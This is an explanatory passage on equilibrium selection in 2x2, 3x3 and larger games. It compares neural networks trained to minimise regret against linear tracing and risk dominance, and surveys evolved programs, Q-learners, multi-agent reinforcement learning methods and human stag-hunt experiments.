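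Even those points are weak evidence that the networks favor utilitarian equilibria. In a game with two pure equilibria, networks that don't select the tracing equilibrium usually have only one other pure equilibrium to select, and when the tracing equilibrium isn't utilitarian, the other one usually is. The same caveat applies to a result from the draft. When a 3x3 game had a payoff-dominant equilibrium that differed from the tracing equilibrium, the networks chose the payoff-dominant one 34% of the time, compared with less than 1% in 2x2 games.

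The networks select the tracing equilibrium more often when the two criteria agree. But high payoffs at an equilibrium also tend to increase the losses from deviating from it, so the tracing equilibrium is probably favored by a wider margin in those games.

### Are there too many equilibria to choose from?

The revised paper gives the share of test games with several equilibria as 20.7%, but its table covers 38,591 of 131,072 games, or 29.4%. The 20.7% is almost certainly the share with more than one pure equilibrium. In a random 3x3 game, each player's best reply to each opposing action is equally likely to be any of the three actions, so 19.8% of games have two pure equilibria and 0.8% have three, for a total of 20.6%.

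About 3% of the games in the table have three pure equilibria. Even if the networks failed to select the tracing equilibrium in all of them, that would explain only about 3 of the 24.5 points.

Mixed equilibria may matter much more. About 30% of the games in the table have at most one pure equilibrium, so their other equilibria are mixed. Apart from ties, every 2x2 game with several equilibria has two pure ones. In a 3x3 game, linear tracing can select a mixed equilibrium even when a pure one exists, as in this example.

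| | Heads | Tails | Out |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Heads** | 4, 2 | 2, 4 | 0, 0 |
| **Tails** | 2, 4 | 4, 2 | 0, 0 |
| **Out** | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

In this version of matching pennies, which adds a third action called Out, the only pure equilibrium is (Out, Out). Against the uniform prior, Heads and Tails each yield 2 on average and Out yields 1/3, so neither player starts with Out. Row wants to match Column's choice, and Column wants to avoid a match, so tracing ends at the mixed equilibrium in which each player chooses Heads half the time and Tails half the time.

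According to the draft, the networks rarely play mixed strategies in 3x3 games with several equilibria. If they also rarely mix when tracing selects a mixed equilibrium, those games could account for many of the disagreements. But the draft's cutoff of 0.1 may undercount mixed play. In games with no pure equilibrium, its networks were on average 0.122 away from the nearest equilibrium, so the cutoff would exclude many attempts to play a mixed one.

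One indirect clue is that the revised paper's test of raising the payoffs at a chosen pure equilibrium used 16,495 of the 16,564 2x2 games with several equilibria, but only 30,678 of the 38,594 such 3x3 games. The games left out may be those where the networks were not close to a pure equilibrium, which would be about 21% of the 3x3 games and 0.4% of the 2x2 games. Counting the nearest equilibrium as the networks' choice is less reliable in such games, because their imprecisely mixed strategies can be closer to the wrong mixed equilibrium than to the one they are approaching.

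### Had the networks finished learning?

Regret falls slowly in 3x3 games. In the draft, it fell quickly at first and then declined as a power of the number of updates. The exponents that Condorelli and Furlan report imply that halving the regret takes about 6 times as much training in 2x2 games and 23 times as much in 3x3 games. They estimate that the 3x3 networks might need another 380 billion updates to match the 2x2 networks, about 45,000 times as many as they had. Using much larger networks, as the draft did, didn't help much either. After a rough conversion to the same units, their regret was about 0.01, compared with 0.012 for the revised networks.

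The 3x3 networks are also less consistent. The table shows how much their strategies changed in four of the tests from the previous section.

| Change to the game | 2x2 | 3x3 |
|---|---|---|
| Swap the two players | 0.008 | 0.071 |
| Reorder the actions | 0.005 | 0.056 |
| Change payoffs but not best replies | 0.048 | 0.129 |
| Raise payoffs at the chosen equilibrium | 0.000 | 0.001 |

As with the 2x2 results, the text of the paper gives lower averages than its summary table, such as 0.039 for reordering the actions.

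Incomplete learning is therefore real, but two pieces of evidence show that it can't simply be imprecise or arbitrary play. The first is that the draft's 81% agreement (rounded to 80% in its abstract) covers only games where the networks had come within 0.1 of an equilibrium. About 85% of the games with several equilibria passed this cutoff, assuming that the draft's test set had about as many of them as the revised one. The networks had settled in these games, but 19% of the time on something other than the tracing equilibrium. If the revised networks behave similarly, about two thirds of their misses are of this kind.

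The reordering test also limits how many misses can be arbitrary. A 3x3 game has 36 possible orders of the actions. For a network that always plays pure strategies, the average distance in this test is at least as large as the share of orders in which it departs from its most common choice. If we treat the strategies as pure, a distance of 0.056 means that each network departs from that choice in at most about 6% of cases, and that one or both networks depart in at most about 11%. So at least 13 of the 24.5 points come from games where the networks' most common choice across the orders is not the tracing equilibrium.

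Such regular misses could still come from too little training. For instance, a network may be too coarse to distinguish two similar games in which tracing selects different equilibria, and so make the same mistake in every order. In that case, more training would raise agreement, though probably slowly.

### Which prior did the tracing use?

In 3x3 games such as Young's, the result of tracing can depend on the prior. Condorelli and Furlan don't state which prior they used in either version of the paper, and the description of their public code on Ecosyste.ms doesn't include it. Bernhard von Stengel wrote the tracing code, but that doesn't identify the prior, because the standard methods for two-player games can start from any prior.

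The 2x2 results are consistent with the uniform and bicentric priors but rule out some others. If the prior were drawn at random or favoured the first action in the table, tracing would often select a different equilibrium, and the networks could not have matched it in 99% of games. The uniform prior is the more likely of the two, because the bicentric prior compares only two equilibria at a time. Using it in larger games requires a way to combine the comparisons, and Condorelli and Furlan mention none.

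Neither version claims to apply Harsanyi and Selten's full theory, and the draft's results show that it doesn't. In about a third of the draft's 3x3 games with a payoff-dominant equilibrium, tracing selected a different equilibrium. Such disagreements should be very rare under the full theory, which puts payoff dominance first. Neither version mentions removing dominated actions before tracing either.

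### What happens when the third action is dominated?

The choice of benchmark matters even in 3x3 games that reduce to 2x2 games when one dominated action is removed for each player. The earlier test used 8,176 such games, about 21% of the 3x3 games with several equilibria. The average distance of 0.043 means that the 2x2 and 3x3 networks can have made opposite choices in at most about 4% of them. Since the 2x2 networks nearly always choose the risk-dominant equilibrium, the 3x3 networks must choose the smaller game's risk-dominant equilibrium in at least about 90% of these cases.

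The pairwise test selects the same equilibrium, because the bicentric prior puts no weight on dominated actions. But tracing from the uniform prior can select the other equilibrium, as in the earlier common-payoff game with the dominated action C.

A rough calculation suggests that, with a uniform prior, the dominated actions change the tracing result in a fifth to a quarter of random games of this kind. They matter this often because payoffs against the dominated action vary as much as payoffs against the other two, and the uniform prior gives all three actions equal weight. If Condorelli and Furlan used this prior without first removing dominated actions, these games alone would account for 4 or 5 of the 24.5 points. The networks would have chosen the risk-dominant equilibrium of the smaller game in those cases, so it would be hard to call their choices failures of risk dominance.

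If tracing was computed with the bicentric prior, or after removing dominated actions, the networks would have agreed with it in at least 90% of these games. They would then have to disagree with it in at least 28% of the other 3x3 games to produce the overall figure. Most of the disagreement would therefore come from games in which at least one player still has three actions after dominated ones are removed.

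The test with dominated actions also helps show whether the starting point explains the networks' choices. Untrained 3x3 networks play every action with a probability of roughly 1/3, including dominated ones. If this early play determined which equilibrium they reached, adding a dominated action should often change the outcome, but it rarely does. The starting point could still matter if the networks abandon dominated actions before they choose between equilibria. This is plausible because some other action is better than a dominated one whatever the opponent does, while the better equilibrium action depends on the opponent.

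### What happened in 4x4 and 5x5 games?

Condorelli and Furlan also trained networks on 4x4 and 5x5 games. The networks had 2,048 units per layer and played about 4.3 billion games. Their average MaxReg was 0.02 in 4x4 games and 0.03 in 5x5 games, compared with 0.18 and 0.17 for random play. In games without a pure equilibrium, their average was 0.04 and 0.05.

Nobody has reported how often these networks choose the tracing equilibrium, so we can't tell whether agreement keeps falling as games grow. But Condorelli and Furlan checked whether networks for larger games play like networks for smaller ones when the extra actions are dominated. The table shows the average distance between the networks' strategies.

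| Actions left for each player | 3x3 network | 4x4 network | 5x5 network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.039 | 0.039 | 0.046 |
| 3 | – | 0.095 | 0.094 |
| 4 | – | – | 0.128 |

Adding more dominated actions makes little difference. A 5x5 network plays a 2x2 game with three dominated actions added per player almost as consistently as a 3x3 network plays a 2x2 game with one added per player. But the distance more than doubles when each player has three useful actions instead of two. The difficulty therefore depends on the number of useful actions rather than the size of the payoff table.

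These averages may include games with only one equilibrium, where there is nothing to select between. If so, disagreement in games with several equilibria could be much higher. A distance of 0.095 is therefore not good evidence that separately trained networks select the same equilibrium when there are three useful actions.

### Does learning follow a different rule?

Learning agents may follow a rule that matches risk dominance in nearly every 2x2 game but differs from linear tracing in 3x3 games. The disagreements with linear tracing that don't depend on the order of the actions are consistent with this explanation, but they aren't enough to identify the rule.

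The networks' choices may follow the kind of logit path that Liu and colleagues use, since the networks also start close to random play and respond gradually to payoffs. But Zhang's examples showed that the ordinary form of this path can be very sensitive to dominated actions. The networks are not very sensitive to them, so neither the ordinary logit path nor tracing from the uniform prior fully describes their choices.

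The networks' rule may also depend on how much each player has at stake. Linear tracing gives the same result in any two games with the same best replies, whereas the replicator dynamic may not. Changing payoffs without changing best replies altered the 3x3 networks' strategies by 0.129 on average, more than twice as much as reordering the actions. This suggests that stakes matter to some extent, but the changes can also make the relevant payoff differences very small after normalisation, and so harder for the networks to detect. The 2x2 networks also did worse on this test than on reordering, yet they chose the risk-dominant equilibrium in 99% of ordinary test games.

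The fall may also come from the mechanism in the previous section, in which a network plays similar games in similar ways, much as if payoffs were noisy. Frankel, Morris and Pauzner's results suggest that with three actions, the outcome may depend on the details of the noise. For a network, the equivalent would be how sharply its strategy changes from one game to the next, which may vary with its size and training.

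If this mechanism is at work, the networks should choose an equilibrium nearly every time when the two players' thresholds for it add up to less than 1. Their choices should vary more in games where no equilibrium meets this condition. Nobody has sorted the results by this condition.

### Measurements that would separate the explanations

The easiest measurement requires no new training. Condorelli and Furlan could run the linear tracing procedure on the same test games from the uniform prior, with and without dominated actions, and then apply the pairwise test and the full 1988 theory. If one of these methods selected the same equilibrium as the networks in, say, 95% of games, the choice of benchmark would explain most of the fall in agreement. According to Ecosyste.ms, the public code already includes commands for generating a labelled set of games and evaluating trained networks on it.

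The analysis should also split the results by the number of pure equilibria and by whether tracing selects a mixed one. If agreement were close to 99% whenever tracing selected a pure equilibrium, the problem would be with mixed strategies rather than with choosing between conventions. Reporting the distance to the nearest equilibrium for each miss would show how many of the networks' apparent choices are imprecise play.

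One could train ten or twenty pairs of networks from different random weights and compare their choices in games with several equilibria to help separate incomplete learning from a different rule. If the pairs agreed with each other in 95% of these games but with tracing in only 76%, they would almost certainly share a rule, or at least a shortcoming that doesn't depend on the random start. If they often disagreed with each other, the outcome would depend on chance in training. Measuring agreement with tracing at several stages of training and for several sizes of network would show whether agreement is still rising with more training or larger networks.

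In Zhang's common-payoff game, the pairwise test, the logit path and tracing from the uniform prior each select a different equilibrium. Entering this game in Condorelli and Furlan's online tool would show which of the three methods, if any, their 3x3 networks match. One game would not establish a rule, but testing the networks on thousands of random games where the three methods disagree would distinguish the methods much better than the overall figure of 76%, which includes many games where they all select the same equilibrium.

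## Do other artificial learners choose in the same way?

In *Cold play*, Lensberg and Schenk-Hoppé (2021) evolved computer programs to play games. Like Condorelli and Furlan's networks, these programs learn from a stream of different games and choose the risk-dominant equilibrium in 2x2 games. Other learners choose differently, and much of the difference seems to come from what they observe and which games they train on.

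### Programs that evolve

Each of Lensberg and Schenk-Hoppé's agents uses two short programs to evaluate every pair of actions in the payoff table. The first program computes a score for each player from that player's deviation losses, which are the amounts the player would lose by switching to each of the other actions. In a 3x3 game, each player has two such losses at every pair, and a loss is negative if switching would raise the player's payoff. The second program combines the two players' scores into one number. The agent then plays its own action from the pair with the highest number.

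Lensberg and Schenk-Hoppé carried out 100 runs, each starting with 2,000 randomly programmed agents and 1,000 random games with two to ten actions per player. The agents play these games against random opponents. In small tournaments, copies of the winners' programs replace the losers', sometimes with parts exchanged or an instruction changed at random. Ten new games then replace old ones, and the cycle repeats 100,000 times.

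Most of the surviving programs follow nearly the same rule. For each pair of actions, they add up each player's deviation losses, and they choose the pair with the largest product of the two sums, provided that some pair has a positive sum for both players. In a 2x2 game each player has only one deviation loss, so this is the product rule. In a stag hunt where a share of a stag is worth 1, the agents all hunt stag if a hare is worth less than 1/2 and all hunt hare if it is worth more.

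This agreement with risk dominance is weaker evidence than it looks. The programs receive only deviation losses, which measure how much a player loses by leaving an equilibrium but not how much the players earn there, so they could not have learned payoff dominance. Lensberg and Schenk-Hoppé also multiplied each player's payoffs by a random factor before the programs saw them, which penalised any rule that depended on units. These two features build in much of Harsanyi and Selten's invariance axiom. Evolution added equal weight for both players' losses. A program could have put more weight on its own losses, but two agents who did so would sometimes have aimed at different equilibria.

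In larger games, the rule can select actions that are not an equilibrium, because large losses from some deviations can outweigh a gain from another. In one game, each player gives the other between 0 and 7 units and earns (9 − gift given) × (1 + gift received). Giving nothing is always best, yet the evolved agents give 1. When both give 1, a player would gain 2 by giving nothing but lose between 2 and 12 by giving more. The losses minus the gain total 40, compared with total losses of 28 when both give nothing.

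Across all sizes of game, the agents played a pure equilibrium in 86.2% of the games that had at least one. In games with exactly one, an agent that switched to the equilibrium strategy would have earned 7.76 on average instead of 9.09, because the other agents would not have played their equilibrium strategies. In a population of equilibrium players, an evolved agent would have earned 7.51 and the equilibrium players 8.69. Neither way of playing can easily invade a population that uses the other, so choosing a rule for playing games is itself a coordination problem.

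These averages don't show which equilibrium the agents choose in 3x3 games, but we can apply the rule by hand. In Young's game, each player's losses add up to 7 at (1, 1), 9 at (2, 2) and 11 at (3, 3), so the rule selects (3, 3), while linear tracing from the uniform prior selects (2, 2). In the stag hunt with Wait, the sums are 1.5 at Stag and 3.5 at Hare, so the rule selects Hare, while Harsanyi and Selten's pairwise test selects Stag. The evolved rule therefore extends risk dominance to larger games differently from both linear tracing and the pairwise test.

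The rule also responds to dominated actions. Suppose each stag hunter has a third action that is always worse than Hare, paying −10 against Stag and 2 against Hare. The sum of losses rises from 1 to 15 at (Stag, Stag) but only from 3 to 4 at (Hare, Hare), so the rule switches from Hare to Stag. By contrast, Condorelli and Furlan's networks mostly ignored dominated actions.

A small technical change produced a different extension. The first program normally starts with its memory set to zero. When Lensberg and Schenk-Hoppé filled the memory with random values, 46 of 100 runs evolved programs that multiply a player's losses rather than add them. These programs played the equilibrium at least 99% of the time in games with exactly one pure equilibrium.

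Adding losses gives the same result as multiplying them in 2x2 games, but the results can differ in larger games. For example, a symmetric 3x3 game might have one equilibrium with losses of 10 and 1 and another with losses of 5 and 4. Adding favours the first, by 11 to 9, and multiplying favours the second, by 20 to 10. Learners that agree in every 2x2 game with a risk-dominant equilibrium can therefore disagree when there is a third action.

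### Earlier neural networks

Zizzo and Sgroi (2001), in *Bounded-Rational Behavior by Neural Networks in Normal Form Games*, trained networks on 2,000 random 3x3 games, each with exactly one pure equilibrium, using the equilibrium action as the right answer. On new games of this kind, the networks found the equilibrium about 60% of the time.

Zizzo and Sgroi then tested 60 networks on 2,000 games with two or three pure equilibria. Although the networks had not been trained on such games, they made a clear choice about 85% of the time. Different networks tended to choose the same action, even when they had trained on different games. Training on games that offer no choice of equilibrium can therefore produce a preference among equilibria.

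The best predictor of a network's choice was the best reply to an opponent who best-replies to the uniform prior. The next best was the best reply to the uniform prior. Whether an action was part of the utilitarian equilibrium had a much smaller effect. The networks therefore seem to have learned something like the first steps of reasoning from the uniform prior, from which tracing can also start.

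Those steps are not enough for two players to coordinate. In the asymmetric 2x2 game, the players fail to coordinate if both best-reply to the uniform prior, and fail again if both then best-reply to those choices. Zizzo and Sgroi's networks learned from a teacher rather than from playing each other, so their training never penalised such failures.

In *Transfer of conflict and cooperation from experienced games to new games*, Spiliopoulos (2015) trained neural networks without a teacher. Populations of ten networks played 70,000 random 2x2 games, with a new opponent each time. After each game, a network adjusted its weights towards the best reply to the action its opponent had just taken. Some populations trained on only one of seven types of game, such as prisoner's dilemmas or zero-sum games, and one trained on a mixture of all seven. Spiliopoulos then switched learning off and tested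 each population on every type.

The networks' choices in stag hunts depended heavily on which games they had trained on. After training on the mixture, they favoured the risk-dominant equilibrium over the payoff-dominant one 73% of the time. This rose to 99% after training on prisoner's dilemmas and nearly 100% after zero-sum games. Training on games without conflict, where one outcome is best for both players, made them much more likely to choose the payoff-dominant equilibrium.

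The learning rule helps to explain this, because it uses only which action would have been better, not by how much. If other agents hunt stag 60% of the time, the rule pushes a network towards Stag in 60% of games, whether a hare is worth 1 or 3.9. Stag hunts alone therefore would not teach these networks to favour an equilibrium because it is safer, so the preference has to come from similar games. Raising the payoff for hunting hare while the other player hunts stag eventually turns a stag hunt into a prisoner's dilemma, where the action corresponding to Hare is always better. Condorelli and Furlan's networks, by contrast, adjust in proportion to regret, so the sizes of the payoffs affect them directly.

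Networks trained on one type of game also learned shortcuts that failed on other types. Those trained on prisoner's dilemmas found the equilibrium in 99.8% of new prisoner's dilemmas but only 0.4% of games without conflict. Those trained on the mixture found it in 90% of the prisoner's dilemmas and 84% of the games without conflict. Condorelli and Furlan likewise found that their networks failed to generalise when the training games covered too few patterns of best replies.

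Spiliopoulos had previously trained similar populations on random 2x2 games and random 3x3 games. He reports that the 2x2 networks almost always played pure equilibria, while the 3x3 networks resembled human players in their shortcuts and choice of equilibrium.

### Q-learners in a repeated stag hunt

Learners that play the same game repeatedly can take past and future rounds into account. Kimbrough and Lu (2005), in *Simple reinforcement learning agents*, paired Q-learners that remember the last outcome and value a payoff in the next round at 95% of the same payoff now. Each pair played 200,000 rounds.

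In their stag hunt, each player gets 5 if both hunt stag, and a player who hunts stag alone gets 0. A player who hunts hare gets 3 if the partner hunts stag and *δ* if the partner also hunts hare. A player loses 2 by deviating from (Stag, Stag) and *δ* by deviating from (Hare, Hare), so Hare is risk dominant when *δ* is above 2. The table shows how often both players hunted stag in the last 100 rounds, averaged over 100 pairs. One group explored at a constant rate of 1%. The other used the softmax rule with steadily falling exploration before switching to the same 1% rate.

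| *δ* | Risk-dominant equilibrium | Both hunt stag, constant exploration | Both hunt stag, falling exploration |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Stag | 89% | 97% |
| 2 | neither | 78% | 95% |
| 2.5 | Hare | 59% | 86% |
| 3 | Hare | 53% | 35% |

Kimbrough and Lu conclude that high payoffs drive the results of repeated play. Most of their stag hunts can't separate this explanation from risk dominance, because (Stag, Stag) has the higher payoffs and is also risk dominant when *δ* is below 2. In the last two rows, the two criteria favor different equilibria, and Stag is still the more common outcome in three of the four cases. Risk dominance does have some influence, since players hunt hare more often as *δ* rises, but there is no sharp change when *δ* passes 2.

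Because these learners value future rewards, they have a reason to try Stag that the table of deviation losses leaves out. When *δ* is 2.5, a hunter who gives up a hare for one round loses 2.5 in that round, but gains 2.5 in every later round if this leads both players to hunt stag from then on.

Results from the prisoner's dilemma confirm that the learners are not simply playing the one-round game. Defecting is always better in a single round, but in a version with payoffs of 3 for mutual cooperation and 1 for mutual defection, both players cooperated in 57% of rounds with constant exploration and 75% with falling exploration. These results therefore don't contradict risk dominance in one-round games, but they show that it can be a poor guide to what patient learners will do.

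Kimbrough and Lu also tested the earlier meeting game, which has no risk-dominant equilibrium. The learners spent about half of all rounds at each pure equilibrium and failed to coordinate in only 2%, although Harsanyi and Selten's theory selects the mixed equilibrium. In another 100 trials, 11 pairs learned to take turns.

### Why the best equilibrium can be hard to reach

In a 1998 paper, Caroline Claus and Craig Boutilier studied Q-learners in games where both players always receive the same payoff. Their best-known example is the climbing game.

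| | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | 11 | −30 | 0 |
| **2** | −30 | 7 | 6 |
| **3** | 0 | 0 | 5 |

The pure equilibria are (1, 1), worth 11 to each player, and (2, 2), worth 7. Both players prefer (1, 1) to every other outcome, so they have no conflict of interest. But if one chooses action 1 while the other chooses action 2, each loses 30.

An independent learner tracks only the average payoff of each of its own actions. Early on, its partner explores almost at random, so action 1 averages −6.3 for both players, and action 2 averages −5.7 for Row and −7.7 for Column. Action 3 averages 1.7 for Row and 3.7 for Column, so both learn to play it. Row then finds that action 2 earns 6 against Column's action 3, and Column finds that action 2 earns 7 against Row's action 2. The players' payoff rises from 5 to 6 to 7 and stays there, because neither can gain by changing actions alone.

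Both players would have to change at about the same time to reach 11. Action 1 is Row's best choice only when Column plays action 1 more than 61% of the time, if Column divides the rest of its play equally between actions 2 and 3.

Linear tracing from the uniform prior takes the same route. Both players start at action 3, Row switches to action 2 at *t* = 22/25, and Column follows at *t* = 34/37. Harsanyi and Selten's pairwise test also favours (2, 2). Without action 3, the deviation losses are 41 at (1, 1) and 37 at (2, 2), so the better equilibrium, (1, 1), is also risk-dominant. Action 3 therefore leads the learners away from the better equilibrium, although it belongs to neither. Lensberg and Schenk-Hoppé's rule would choose (1, 1) even with action 3 in the game, because under that rule the 30-point penalty counts against leaving that equilibrium.

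Giving learners more information does not necessarily help. Claus and Boutilier compared independent learners with learners that track the payoff of every pair of actions. According to Kimbrough and Lu, the comparison suggested that tracking these payoffs may not be critical for convergence. That makes sense in the climbing game, because a player who knows that (1, 1) gives 11 should still choose action 2 if the partner is likely to do so.

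In Claus and Boutilier's penalty game, each player receives 10 at (1, 1) or (3, 3), 2 at (2, 2), and a negative payoff *k* when one plays 1 and the other plays 3. All other outcomes give 0. Against a partner who chooses at random, actions 1 and 3 each average (10 + *k*)/3 and action 2 averages 2/3, so learners initially prefer action 2, the safe action, when *k* is below −8. Even players who trust each other to aim for the highest payoff need a convention to choose between the two equilibria that give it.

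### Can earlier training change the choice?

Sampat first trained networks to select payoff-dominant equilibria and then tested whether they continued to do so. Her networks are smaller than Condorelli and Furlan's but, like theirs, minimise squared regret. Her networks played two million stag hunts before playing any random games.

In the first stage, each player received between 6 and 10 at the payoff-dominant equilibrium, between 1 and 3 at the other pure equilibrium, and between −5 and 0 when they failed to coordinate. The payoff-dominant equilibrium was nearly always risk dominant too. Sampat then tested the networks on stag hunts where the payoff-dominant equilibrium was not risk dominant, and they chose it in 93.4% of those games.

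In the second stage, a share of a stag was worth 5, hunting stag alone gave a payoff of −2, and the value of a hare rose gradually from 1 to 4.5. If a hare is worth the same whatever the other player does, Hare becomes risk dominant once its value passes 1.5, about a seventh of the way through. The networks still kept hunting stag, and their score on the test rose to 99.5%. When both hunt stag, both networks' regret is zero, so training does not push them towards Hare. Minimising squared regret therefore does not lead to the risk-dominant equilibrium from every starting point.

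The networks next played three million random games. Early in this phase, the share of payoff-dominant choices on the test fell to zero and stayed negligible. The networks had almost no regret in stag hunts, so the change must have started with other games, through the weights that a network uses for all games. This is consistent with the idea that networks play similar games in similar ways, and that this helps determine which equilibrium they select.

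Sampat reports that the networks mostly ended with mixed strategies and only rarely at the risk-dominant equilibrium. Their average MaxReg of 0.14 was closer to that of random play than to that of Condorelli and Furlan's networks, which had about 700 times as many updates on random games. Short training may not be the only reason for the high regret, since regret in Condorelli and Furlan's 2024 draft fell sharply within the first few hundred updates.

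The networks may also have learned a simpler rule than payoff dominance, such as always playing the first action. Sampat's payoff table lists Stag first. If the training games did too, a network could have played perfectly by following this rule, whatever the payoffs. Training on random games would quickly remove it. After the final phase, Sampat tested the networks on 16 standard games and saw traces of the original preference in three of them. But in all three, the networks played the top-left cell, which could equally be a remnant of playing the first action. Repeating the experiment with the actions in random order would show which preference the networks had learned.

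### Methods that aim for better equilibria

Some researchers change the learning rule instead of the training games. *Pareto Actor-Critic for Equilibrium Selection in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2022) attributes the poor choices of many standard algorithms to each agent's uncertainty about what the others will do during training. Its method applies to no-conflict games, such as the stag hunt and the climbing game, in which one equilibrium gives every agent its highest possible return.

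In an actor-critic algorithm, a critic estimates how good each action is and an actor uses those estimates to choose. The estimates usually depend on how the other agents currently play. In a no-conflict game, an agent can instead value each action by what it would earn if the others responded in the best way for everyone. In the climbing game, actions 1, 2 and 3 are then worth 11, 7 and 5 to Row and 11, 7 and 6 to Column, so both choose action 1 from the start. The paper reports that this method earned higher returns than seven other algorithms across a varied set of games and converged to the best equilibrium in a range of payoff tables. An extended version uses a graph neural network to handle large numbers of agents.

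The method depends on the players having no conflict of interest. In the asymmetric 2x2 game, Row would value A at 3 and B at 2, while Column would value A at 1 and B at 4, so Row would choose A, Column would choose B, and both would get nothing. Even in a stag hunt, an agent that relies on its partner to cooperate gets nothing if the partner has learned to hunt hare.

Random errors can also lead agents to better equilibria. In the climbing game, the common payoff is a potential, so log-linear learning favours (1, 1) in the long run. With *λ* = 1, the players would spend about 97% of their time there. They can get from (2, 2) to (1, 1) through action 3, without incurring the penalty of 30. In the stag hunt, however, log-linear learning selects Hare.

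Zhang and colleagues describe a rule in which agents are either content or discontent. In both games, it selects the outcome with the highest total payoff. A content agent tries a different action with probability *εᶜ*, where *c* is at least the number of agents. This change can make the others discontent. A discontent agent becomes content again with probability *ε*^(1 − payoff), where payoffs are scaled from 0 to 1. All outcomes are about equally hard to leave, but agents settle more easily on those with a high total payoff.

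If we divide the stag hunt's payoffs by 4, the total is 2 at (Stag, Stag) and 1.5 at (Hare, Hare). The long-run ratio of time spent at (Stag, Stag) to time spent at (Hare, Hare) is then roughly 1/√*ε*, apart from a constant factor. 1/√*ε* is 10 when *ε* is 0.01 and 100 when *ε* is 0.0001. But greater reliability takes longer to achieve, because with two agents, a content one experiments at most about once in 10,000 rounds when *ε* is 0.01 and once in 100 million when it is 0.0001.

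Zhang and colleagues extend such rules to games with several stages. A critic estimates the total future payoff of each combination of actions at each stage, and the actor applies the rule to these estimates as if they were an ordinary payoff table. In their two-stage stag hunt, each player gets 3.75 if both hunt stag in both stages and 1 if both hunt hare. They changed only the rule between experiments. Over 100 runs of 10,000 updates, log-linear learning concentrated on Hare, while the rule with content and discontent agents concentrated on Stag. Their guarantees apply only in the long run, and they give no bound on how long learning takes. Agents must also observe one another's actions and store a value for every combination, and the number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of agents.

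## What do people select in games of the same sizes?

People choose the risk-dominant equilibrium far less reliably than Condorelli and Furlan's networks do. *The Determinants of Efficient Behavior in Coordination Games* (Dal Bó, Fréchette and Kim, 2020) pooled data from eight earlier laboratory experiments on stag hunts, in which 970 participants changed partners between rounds and could not communicate before playing.

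Three of these experiments included a game that is the same as Skyrms's stag hunt, apart from the units and a constant added to every payoff. Of the 110 people who played it, 60% hunted stag in the first round and 56% in the eighth. Groups differed widely. By the eighth round, everyone in at least one session was hunting stag, and nobody in at least one other session was. The networks, by contrast, almost always choose Hare in games of this kind.

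Risk dominance still has some influence on people. The table covers the games in which a player who switches from Stag to Hare loses 1 if the other keeps playing Stag. Payoffs are scaled so that each player gets 1 more at (Stag, Stag) than at (Hare, Hare).

| Loss from leaving (Hare, Hare) | Risk-dominant equilibrium | Stag, round 1 | Stag, round 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Stag | 90% | 100% |
| 1 | neither | 69% | 90% |
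| 2.2 | Hare | 73% | 53% |
| 3 | Hare | 60% | 56% |
| 4 | Hare | 41% | 13% |

The more a hunter would lose by leaving (Hare, Hare), the fewer people hunt stag, and the differences grow with experience, though only ten people played the game in the first row. Stag's share does not change suddenly where the risk-dominant equilibrium changes. In the pooled data, its share in round 8 ranges from 0% to 90% across games where Hare is risk dominant.

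### Same best replies, different incentives

*Optimization Incentives and Coordination Failure in Laboratory Stag Hunt Games* (Battalio, Samuelson and van Huyck, 2001) compares three stag hunts in which the best reply to any given belief about the other player is the same. In all three, hunting stag pays 45 if the other player also hunts stag and 0 otherwise. The games differ only in the payoffs for hunting hare.

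| Hare when the other hunts stag | Hare when the other hunts hare | Losses from leaving Stag and Hare |
|---|---|---|
| 35 | 40 | 10 and 40 |
| 40 | 20 | 5 and 20 |
| 42 | 12 | 3 and 12 |

In each game, Stag is the best reply only if the other player hunts stag with probability above 4/5. The products of deviation losses are in the ratio 1 to 16 in every game, so Hare is risk dominant by the same margin in each. But a player who does not choose the best reply loses more than three times as much in the first game as in the third.

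Sixty-four people played each of the three games for 75 rounds, in groups of eight. Battalio and colleagues found that play reached the risk-dominant equilibrium more often when the incentive to best-reply was stronger. In the pooled data, 31% of players hunted stag in round 8 of the first game and 55% in round 8 of the second. People therefore violate Harsanyi and Selten's invariance axiom, which requires the same selection in all three games.

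The gap was already there in the first round, when 53% hunted stag in the first game and 70% in the second, so learning can't explain all of it. Learning may still explain part of it, if people learn faster when mistakes lower their payoffs more.

The three games also differ in other ways. Choosing Hare is almost free of risk in the first game, where its payoff is 35 or 40, but not in the third, where its payoff is 42 or 12. Each player gains only 5 from coordinating on Stag instead of Hare in the first game, compared with 33 in the third.

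A follow-up experiment, *Optimization incentive and relative riskiness in experimental coordination games*, separated the incentive from the relative riskiness of the two actions, measured by their ranges of payoffs. Strengthening the incentive alone did not affect how often people chose each action, but changing relative riskiness alone had a large effect. People may therefore be responding to how widely an action's payoffs vary, which is not a separate factor in the product rule.

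### Sixteen stag hunts on one screen

The earlier experiments used a narrow range of games, and Stag was risk dominant in very few of them. Dal Bó and colleagues therefore ran a new experiment in which 70 students played sixteen stag hunts at once, with a new partner in each of 15 rounds. In every game, each player got 90 if both hunted stag and 60 if both hunted hare. The table shows the percentage who hunted stag in the last round, in bold where Stag is risk dominant.

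| Hare when the other hunts stag | Stag alone pays 40 | 30 | 20 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 85 | 50 | 21 | 11 | 9 |
| 65 | **84** | 36 | 20 | 10 |
| 45 | **96** | **80** | **40** | 19 |
| 25 | **97** | **96** | **91** | **57** |

Averaged over the sixteen games, 63% of choices matched risk dominance in the first round and 79% in the last. The overall share of Stag, the payoff-dominant action, fell from 61% to 51%. The players were therefore moving towards the same criterion as the networks, though still far from the networks' 99%.

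In the exceptions, people seem more willing to try for the better equilibrium when the payoff for hunting stag alone isn't very low. Only 40% hunted stag in the game where a lone stag hunter gets 20 and a hare hunter gets 45 against a stag hunter, although Stag is just barely risk dominant there (the deviation losses are 45 and 40). Half hunted stag in the game at the top left, where a lone stag hunter gets 40, even though Hare is risk dominant by a wide margin.

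Dislike of monetary risk does not explain why so many people avoid Stag. In another version of the experiment, each point gave a 1% chance of winning $35. A player who cares only about the probability of winning should maximise expected points, however much they dislike monetary risk. People behaved nearly the same way in both versions, with no significant differences by the last round.

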